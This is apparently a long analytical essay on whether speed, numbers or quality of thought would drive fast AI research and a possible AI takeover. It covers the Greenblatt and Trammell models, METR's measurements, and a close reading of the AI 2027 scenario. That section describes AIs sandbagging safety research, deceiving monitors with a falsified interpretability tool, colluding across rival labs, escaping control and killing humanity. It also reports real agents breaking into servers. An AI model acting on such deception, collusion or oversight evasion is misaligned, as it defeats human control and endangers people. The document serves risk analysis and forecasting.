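All of these results show that an AI system can surpass a whole field of experts, but the existence of a proof doesn't reveal which advantage produced it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model has an 80% chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. A much weaker model that succeeds on average once in 6,200 attempts has the same chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. If the company behind each model publishes only one correct proof, readers can't tell from the proofs which model is stronger.

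Measuring the success rate at different budgets would distinguish better thought from more of it. The October release gave a rate of about 9.3% at a small budget. If each attempt at any of the 4,000 problems had a 9.3% chance of success, ten attempts at each would produce results on 62% of them. But if the model could always handle 9.3% of the problems and never the rest, ten attempts would produce no more results than one. OpenAI could get much further by buying more chips in the first case, but would need a better model in the second.

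| Measurement | Sign of quality | Sign of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent tries each of many new problems once | It solves many | It solves almost none |
| The same model works with 1, 100 and 10,000 agents | Extra agents solve few extra problems | The share solved keeps rising |
| An older model gets a hundred times as many agents | It still fails | It catches up |
| Someone traces the decisive steps of a proof | They came from one agent, and few others had tried | They came from many agents, or from one success among thousands of failures |

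Agents that share their work are not independent, so they may do better than the formula predicts, by building on each other's partial results, or worse, by all making the same mistake. Running 10,000 agents in isolation and then letting another 10,000 cooperate would show how much cooperation adds. Either experiment would need a model that had not seen the solutions, which is difficult to ensure once the solutions are public. The companies could do this most easily, because they keep older models and the records of failed attempts.

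### Why a perfect checker favours numbers

The weak point in the earlier formula for reviewer-approved plans was f, the chance of approving a bad one. For Lean, f is practically zero, so Lean can identify a single correct proof among a billion attempts without anyone having to recognise a brilliant idea.

Checking each step also prevents mistakes from adding up. Without a checker, a proof with a thousand steps, each 99% likely to be right, would almost always fail, like the thousand-part design in the discussion of nanotechnology. If Lean checks each step and the agent retries the ones that fail, the agent needs about 1,010 attempts to complete all the steps. An agent that is right only one time in ten would still finish after about 10,000 attempts.

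Agents can also build on each other's work without having to trust each other. In August, Claude agents working in parallel wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents needed a great deal of skilled labour but no discovery comparable to the original proof.

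A checker can't replace insight completely, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps reach a proof. If each of a hundred steps had ten valid continuations and only one led to the proof, blind search would face 10^100 paths. The agents must have been good enough to ignore nearly all of them. A better model needs fewer attempts, and a larger group can succeed with a worse model, but adding agents would not have been enough on its own to solve the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis.

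Reliable checks can also improve the model itself, as they did for AlphaZero in Go. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too low for a bomb but could become high enough if the same process continues. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right if what matters is how well the result can be tested, since people find out that a wedding plan has failed only when it is too late to retry.

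### A takeover has no Lean

To use Lean, somebody must first state exactly what they want to prove. Before certifying Alpöge's proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement. They could do this because experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis. "People lose control of the world" has no agreed formal version. An AI could prove that its plan succeeds in a simplified model of the world, but the proof would not reveal that the model had left out something relevant, such as a bank clerk who might become suspicious.

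Checking is already harder where mathematics meets physics. When OpenAI announced its October results, it had Lean proofs for the ones in mathematics and computer science. For a third, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, it relied on experts, including a Nobel laureate, who were still reviewing the argument.

Failure also has worse consequences outside mathematics. OpenAI lost some computing time on the more than 3,600 problems without a published result, and the model could try them again the next day. A takeover plan with the same 9% chance of success would probably fail in public, and people would be much more careful afterwards.

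Some of the steps that an AI could test in advance are mathematical. A faster method of breaking a common cipher, for example, would be both a mathematical result and a way into many computers. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that a large group of AIs could find results like this that every human expert had missed, but much weaker evidence that the same AIs could keep a conspiracy secret for a year.

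## A company of fast AI researchers

An improvement to an AI model is far easier to test than a conspirator's plot, because researchers can train a small model with the new method and see whether it scores higher. Many takeover scenarios rely on this. They start with AIs that are fast and numerous but think no better than good human experts, and these AIs do AI research until they build one that thinks better. This indirect reach of speed and numbers takes time, during which people might notice what is happening and intervene.

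### Three companies with the same chips

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and the forecaster Eli Lifland proposed a way to guess how fast such research would go. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, they imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
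| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years of computing | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose researchers are AIs that work fifty times as fast as people. Like NormalCorp, it has one year of outside time and 10 million chips, but its researchers do fifty years of work in that year. The chips seem fifty times slower to them, so the table lists only 200,000.

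The factor of fifty includes a factor of three from working day and night and some gain from better coordination, so the AIs would think at most about seventeen times as fast as people. Each AI takes about ten H100s to run, so together they use a fifth of the company's chips.

Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, expects SlowCorp to achieve very little. He guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is the same as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp in working time, larger in staff and roughly similar in talent. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty times.

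SlowCorp seems badly handicapped even though it has half a billion chips, which counts against the view that fast AI researchers would add little because experiments need chips. Greenblatt also imagines aliens fifty times slower than us considering the same three companies. For them, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be much like going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is for us. To expect little from AutomatedCorp, we would need a reason to think that extra speed stops helping at about the human pace.

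That is a fair challenge, but only someone who already has a firm view about SlowCorp can get a number from it. Nobody has tested such a view by running a laboratory for a week with 625,000 chips per employee.

### Where the symmetry may break

NormalCorp has 2,500 chips for each researcher, while AutomatedCorp has, in effect, one. Extra researchers may be of little use if they are all waiting for chips, just as a hundred times the usual water would hardly increase a farmer's wheat crop, even though a hundredth of the usual water would greatly reduce it. Greenblatt doubts that this comparison matters much, because the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without making either chips or researchers useless. AutomatedCorp's experiments would also need little computing. Greenblatt suggests that it could train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in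 a week on 100 chips.

One reader of the essay replied that the industry had years to adapt to each increase in computing. A SlowCorp that suddenly appeared today could not finish a normal training run in its week. But if AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints, the field's methods would suit them, and SlowCorp would get much more done. The drop in output from NormalCorp to SlowCorp would then be smaller, which weakens the case for a large gain in the other direction.

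Some steps also have to run in sequence, and the hardware limits how fast each one goes. To AutomatedCorp's researchers, a week-long experiment would seem to last a year, and a three-month training run more than twelve years. By Amdahl's law, these waits would soon take up most of the schedule as the other work sped up.

Adding workers also brings diminishing returns. If k times as many workers do k^λ times as much useful research, λ is 1 when the work divides perfectly and 0 when extra workers add nothing. Greenblatt allows for diminishing returns by giving AutomatedCorp fifty times NormalCorp's staff, but NormalCorp only five times SlowCorp's. The two increases raise research output by about the same factor if λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as companies grow, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. Another reader thought that a thousand research groups might produce the same twenty insights fifty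 times over, and considered a tenfold acceleration more likely than a twentyfold one.

### Taking away speed or copies

A formula of Greenblatt's makes it possible to apply the removal test to AutomatedCorp. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 · (computing for experiments)^0.45

With a λ of 0.3, AutomatedCorp has 50 × 3.2, or about 160, times NormalCorp's labour. With the same computing power, it would make progress 16 times as fast as NormalCorp. If its AIs worked at human pace, the extra copies alone would make it only 1.9 times as fast. With 4,000 AIs working at fifty times human pace, it would still be 8.6 times as fast. Greater talent would raise all these figures. If it doubled the value of each researcher's work, AutomatedCorp would be 24 times as fast, so Greenblatt's guess of twenty is consistent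 with his formula.

Making researchers faster therefore helps much more than adding researchers, mainly because a fast researcher doesn't have to divide the work with anyone. But the formula exaggerates this advantage because it leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

### What a swarm gains

Toby Ord's essay "Swarm Scaling" gives some evidence about λ for AI agents. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 475*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research. Four agents working together needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. More generally, using ten times as many agents matched the performance of giving one agent three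 to five times as many tokens, so λ was between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an explosion of self-improvement less likely. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra copies would now make AutomatedCorp 2.8 to 4.5 times as fast, instead of 1.9 times, even if each copy ran no faster.

Swarms can also be a reasonable way to speed up work. With a λ of 0.5, finishing a job eight times faster takes 64 agents and eight times as many tokens. The Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol is up to eight times faster for six times the price. But Ultrafast also speeds up work that can't be divided among agents, which a swarm can't do.

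The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that swarms can greatly increase what AI can do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he considers far more agents than Ord's four. If Ord's trend continued that far, a million agents would match one agent with 729 to 15,625 times as many tokens. That would be a large gain, but it would waste more than 98% of the effort.

Whether the trend continues depends on how many of a task's steps must wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks in which each step can start only after certain earlier ones, and a coordinator starts new agents on whichever steps are ready. Suppose such a task has 1,000 steps of one day each, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 100. No swarm can finish it in less than 100 days, and a swarm that finishes in 100 days has only ten agents busy on average. If every step ran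 fifty times as fast, the minimum would fall to two days.

### When dividing the work is the limit

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks it is implausible that more researchers always mean more progress, however many the company already has, as any λ above zero implies. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between goods and ideas. If a factory doubles its workers, machines and land, it can make at least twice as many robots by doing everything twice. But two teams that invent the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes either, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

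In Trammell's model, the useful research effort E is whichever of two quantities is smaller:

E = min(R, P)

R is the effort available, and P is the most effort that existing methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents as an example. If P were enough for only 20,000 researchers, AutomatedCorp's other 180,000 would add nothing until P increased. Trammell thinks R has usually been scarcer, but that automation could increase R so quickly that P becomes the limit.

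The outcome then depends on how fast P grows:

1. If P grows at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference. Self-improvement can accelerate as in the usual models, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.
2. If P grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
3. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

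Trammell does not claim to know which case applies. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, but Trammell expects this to raise P once rather than indefinitely. The limit applies only to adding more AIs. Each AI could still become faster or better at judging which experiments to run. Developers could also make the AIs more varied, which matters because a hundred Einsteins, Trammell remarks, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

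Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model, more efficient. The experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, then measure how far that point shifts with better coordination tools. They would have to separate the effect of duplication from the tendency of any problem to get harder as the easy improvements run out. If progress kept rising by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in agents, that would support Greenblatt's kind of estimate, while a plateau would support Trammell's.

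### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured

No company yet resembles AutomatedCorp, but by late 2026 AI was doing much of the research at leading AI companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

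The main published measure is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis method, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers.

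METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Allowing for those chips reduces AI's share to less than half.

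Doubling overall progress may require a much larger gain in the researchers' own work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the current figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

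Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired. With a λ of 0.5, it would have needed a hundred times as many people. However, the staff's estimate may be too high. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that faster coding helps only up to a point if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If that other work took half the time before, even instant coding could at most double a team's output.

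Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speedup in October, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

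Both statements can be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work that keeps progress steady. Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without making more progress per year.

Figures from a third company, OpenAI, show a sharper change. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that it has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

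| Company | What it or METR measured | Result | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How much came from extra chips for experiments |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in an internal capability index | Steady | Whether growth would have slowed without AI's help |
| OpenAI | Errors in predicting its own code | Falling seven times as fast | How much came from larger training runs |

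None of these figures directly measures how much faster the AI researchers work. The evidence for a real acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, but the public can't check most of it. A factor of two is also much smaller than Greenblatt's twenty.

### How long the conversion might take

Greenblatt gives four years of ordinary AI progress as an example of a very large gain. If it takes four years to get from OpenAI's o3 to an AI that can do all the research, another four years' worth of progress should lead to something much better than a human researcher. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for quality superintelligence.

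At Anthropic's measured pace, four years' worth of progress would take two years. If AIs like AutomatedCorp's made research more than twenty times as fast, Greenblatt finds it somewhat hard to believe that diminishing returns would keep the first year's progress below three years' worth. At three years' worth a year, the same progress would take sixteen months. If algorithms kept improving twenty times as fast, it would take about four months. This last figure assumes that algorithms provide between half and two-thirds of ordinary progress, as Cotra's estimates imply, and that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. In the technology races that Bostrom tabulated, the winner's lead ranged from one month to five years, so the conversion could finish within a typical lead or take much longer than one.

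The pace probably won't stay constant. At twice the ordinary rate, the first year's worth of progress takes six months. If each later year's worth took 25% less time than the one before, four years' worth would take about 16 months. If each took 10% longer because ideas were getting harder to find, four years' worth would take about 28 months. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's assessment, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit bottlenecks.

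The resulting mind might also be better at some things than at others. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, on which AIs can practise and get a reliable score. An AI may have to learn other skills, such as judging how a finance minister will behave in a crisis, by interacting with the world in real time. If so, AutomatedCorp could take years to produce an AI that is superb at politics, even if it took only months to produce one that is superb at mathematics.

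### What people could notice

AIs that had escaped from their owner would turn labour into research progress much more slowly. Suppose they rented 10,000 chips, a thousandth of what NormalCorp has. By Greenblatt's formula, their research would be about 22 times slower than NormalCorp's, even if they somehow had as much labour. They would therefore do better to stay inside an AI company, which already owns the chips and wants the research done.

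In that case the research would not be secret. The company's staff would see the models improving and would mostly be pleased. They would find it harder to tell whether the AIs had also passed their own aims on to the next model, since few people could follow fifty years of work in one year.

Outsiders would know less than the company about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thinks those models may already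 have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not announce until 10 November that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and it said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the skills that matter most to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Assessments take time as well. During the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, the company made about five months' worth of progress by the earlier standard. AutomatedCorp would have made more than two years' worth in the same period.

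## AI 2027: all three advantages in sequence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company much like AutomatedCorp, and gives every step a date. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is a co-author. In the story, OpenBrain uses its AIs to build better AIs and loses control of them in late 2027. By mid-2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in charge.

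AI 2027 is a forecast in story form, published in April 2025 after about 25 war games and comments from more than a hundred people. In the story, OpenBrain's AIs first become numerous and fast, then surpass people at AI research, and finally at everything.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The last column of the table compares how quickly OpenBrain improves its algorithms with how quickly its staff could do so without AI.

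| Model | Date | Copies | Speed, in multiples of human pace | Ability | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Not given | Not given | A well-read but scatterbrained employee | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | Not given | Almost the best human research engineer, but worse than most OpenBrain scientists at choosing what to study | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | The best human coder | 4, rising to 25 by August |
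| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50, later 60 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | 100, later 200 | Far better than any human at AI research, and by mid-2028 at everything | Not given |

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives Agent-3 the thinking capacity of six million people, Agent-4 that of fifteen million, and Agent-5, at its later speed, that of eighty million.

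The figures in AI 2027 mostly agree with one another, and the two discrepancies below don't change the plot. AI 2027 equates the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 of the best human coders, or four copies per coder, but a footnote gives about eight copies per coder, which would make only 25,000 coders. The alternative ending has half a million copies of Agent-4 instead of 300,000.

The speeds in AI 2027 are realistic. A chart in the story puts human thought at ten words a second. OpenAI announced a speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, which is about 56 times that pace, so a single stream can already think as fast as Agent-4.

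The dates depend on how much research the AIs can do in a few months. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, estimates that people working without AI help would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain does it in five months, almost ten times as fast, which is consistent with the rates in the table.

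### Which advantage carries which event

Until August 2027, the research relies on the number and speed of the AIs. Agent-3 writes all the code, but people still have better judgment about which experiments to run, and in June the research would slow by half without them. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that beyond a speedup of about 25 times, computing power for experiments is so scarce that the AIs must choose experiments better than the best human researchers do. From Agent-4 onwards, the research therefore also relies on the quality of the AIs' thinking.

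Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. It aims to keep doing research and gaining influence. Speed helps hide this, because people already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. Quality also helps, because Agent-4 is much cleverer than the copies of Agent-3 that monitor it. The misalignment is also harder to detect because, since March, the models have reasoned in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. This last obstacle does not depend on speed or quality, since a slow and stupid AI could be just as illegible.

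The monitors still become suspicious. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Its members know that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. This vote determines which of the story's two endings follows.

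Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the company's trust mainly through quality. It builds a tool for reading AI thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. By December, generals, Cabinet members and leading members of Congress consult Agent-5 for hours a day. Its numbers and speed let it advise all of them, and its quality makes the advice useful.

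In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other. Both countries give their AIs factories, and in 2029 they replace the two AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve humanity but serves the AIs instead. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 spreads a dozen diseases that stay dormant until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones hunt down the survivors.

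AI 2027 leaves some of these steps unexplained. It describes how two AIs could enforce a treaty by designing a successor together, but not how they could negotiate one without either government noticing. It also doesn't explain how Consensus-1 tests its diseases, and it gives no speed or number of copies for Consensus-1.

### At human speed

In the first hypothetical, OpenBrain's AIs think at human speed while DeepCent's stay fast. In August 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at 25 times the human rate and DeepCent's at ten times. By Greenblatt's formula, losing a thirtyfold speed advantage would slow OpenBrain to about four times the human rate. DeepCent, which is two months behind, would catch up in a little over three months, so OpenBrain would lose its lead in November, when it deploys Agent-5 in the story.

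If everybody's AIs thought at human speed, OpenBrain would probably stay ahead, because it has twice as much computing power as DeepCent. But the step from Agent-4 to Agent-5 would take about 17 months instead of two. That would give the safety team time to finish its tests and diplomats time to discuss the pause that China offers in November, though we can't tell from the story whether they would use it.

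The schedule therefore requires speed, but the takeover requires it only if people would have used the extra fifteen months well.

### With a few hundred copies

Three hundred copies of Agent-4, running at fifty times human speed, do as much thinking as 15,000 people, and each copy is better at AI research than anyone alive. OpenBrain allows only about 200 of its staff to work on its secret models. If λ, which measures how well research divides among extra workers, is between 0.3 and 0.5, cutting Agent-4 from 300,000 copies to 300 would slow progress from 50 times the rate without AI to between 7 and 16 times. Agent-5 would then arrive after six to thirteen months. Losing the copies would slow the research no more than losing the speed would.

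A few hundred copies might even be enough to capture the government. A copy that thinks a hundred times faster than people talk can hold about a hundred conversations by switching between them, so 300 copies of Agent-5 could advise 30,000 officials at once. They would be too few to serve the general public, as Agent-5 does from 2028, or to direct every builder in the new industrial zones through a phone or glasses, though they could direct the foremen.

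Removing the advantages in both speed and numbers has a much larger effect. By the same formula, 300 copies of Agent-4 working at human pace would take four and a half to ten years to produce Agent-5. The scenario therefore requires an advantage in speed or numbers, but either one is sufficient given enough time.

### With the ability of the best human experts

The political persuasion would probably still work. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on superhuman persuasion, and they think the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of "a typical corporate lobbyist". Agent-5 mostly tells people what they already want to hear, that the AI is safe and that America can beat China. It also has an advantage that has little to do with skill. It faces less competition than an ordinary lobbyist, because nearly everyone in power is taking advice from copies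 of the same AI.

Deceiving OpenBrain's own experts is harder. Good engineers can build a device that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen's did with diesel engines, and regulators took about six years to catch them. But those regulators were not reading the engineers' code every day. Agent-4 arouses suspicion even though it is better at AI research than any human, so an AI no better than its inspectors would probably give them clearer evidence of deception.

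The alternative ending shows how much the deception also depends on cooperation between copies. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts, so they have to send each other messages in English. Investigators then question isolated copies about the details of their research. The copies can all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they can't coordinate their answers to follow-up questions. Their lies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Skalse proposed much the same measure for a population of human-level AIs, and here it works on AIs that are better than people at the subject under investigation.

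An expert-level Agent-4 would also struggle to build Agent-5. In the story, Agent-4 learns to understand its own workings well enough to rewrite much of itself as readable code and to choose its successor's goals. No human has done either. Fifteen million experts' worth of thinking might eventually achieve both, but *AI 2027* limits the research speedup to about 25 times without superhuman judgment, which would at least halve the pace.

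### Factories and robots

Most of the story takes place after the AIs have surpassed people. Eight months pass between Agent-3 and Agent-5, and another two years and seven months before the final attack. OpenBrain's AIs spend that time obtaining an industry that can keep them running without human help, which Karnofsky's AIs lack. At the end of 2027 people could probably still switch Agent-5 off if it attempted a coup, but by late 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a fight.

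Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that buying and assembling equipment, building the robots and shipping them determine the pace here. They suggest that converting a tenth of American car factories, which together make about a million cars a month, might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the main ending, production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

AI 2027 assumes that factories convert about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941 and took three years to reach one aircraft an hour. At five times the speed, that would take about seven months. AI 2027 argues that superintelligent managers could be on the phone to every worker and supplier at once. It also cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, but doesn't take the figure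 at face value.

AI 2027 predicts that a fully robotic economy would double in about a year, and faster while it can trade with the human economy, which takes about twenty years to double. As evidence that a year is possible, it includes a calculation that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the factory produces cars rather than more factories, and its steel, glass and chips come from mines, mills and plants that together weigh far more than it does. A self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce all of them.

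Even yearly doubling seems too slow for the scenario. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, it would add roughly 20 million robots by early 2030, or one for every 18 square kilometres of sea. By then, robots and their factories supposedly fill large parts of the ocean. AI 2027 does suggest that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or even hours, like that of algae, so the scenario may assume a large drop during 2029.

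One reader with data centre experience also objected to the earlier dates. Technicians have to inspect the hardware by hand and run it under heavy load until the weak parts fail, and new sites must wait for electricity, so thinking faster does little to shorten these delays.

Others point out that companies have always adopted new technology slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, replies that AI companies may release few products during the months of fastest research. Full superintelligences would then arrive in an otherwise unchanged world, so the slow spread of weaker AI would be a poor guide to how fast they would spread. This reply is reasonable for offices but less helpful for steelworks, where delays come from the furnace as much as from management.

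The AIs can wait because people are helping them and because Agent-5 cares more about certainty than about a few years' delay. Governments waive regulations in the industrial zones, and investors put in trillions of dollars. If the build-up took ten years instead of two and a half, the plan could still succeed, but the AIs would have to keep the trust of several governments through many elections.

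### The forecast and the facts

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Later data raised the overall figure to about 75% in July. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90% by August.

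In the autumn, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the probability of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

AI 2027 was also too cautious in other ways. At the end of 2026, its best public model is still a version of the scatterbrained Agent-1, whereas the real models of that autumn were proving famous conjectures. The real models also seem to have needed less computation to train than expected. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, at least forty times as many as most of the Claude models released in 2026.

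Real AIs have also misbehaved sooner and more openly than those in AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could probably break into servers and survive there by itself, but Agent-2 never tries. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months before that date. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning because it was still in words. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in words, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be considerably more optimistic.

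The story also has a single dominant American company. A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. A shorter lead makes speed more valuable and gives any one company more to lose by stopping to investigate.

### Moving dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues never thought that AGI in 2027 was more likely than not. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for it, while their medians were somewhat later. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which accompanied the story, gave three forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

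Their dates moved later during 2025. In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because its estimate of AI's help before that point was lower. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. In February 2026 a rival model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gave a similar date for the automation of AI research.

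In April, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update moved the dates slightly earlier still, but it also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because a company must train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms.

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. When they extended the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration, they got July or September 2027 for the AI that could replace researchers, depending on how they treated uncertainty. When they instead extended the productivity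 gains reported by staff, they got mid-2028.

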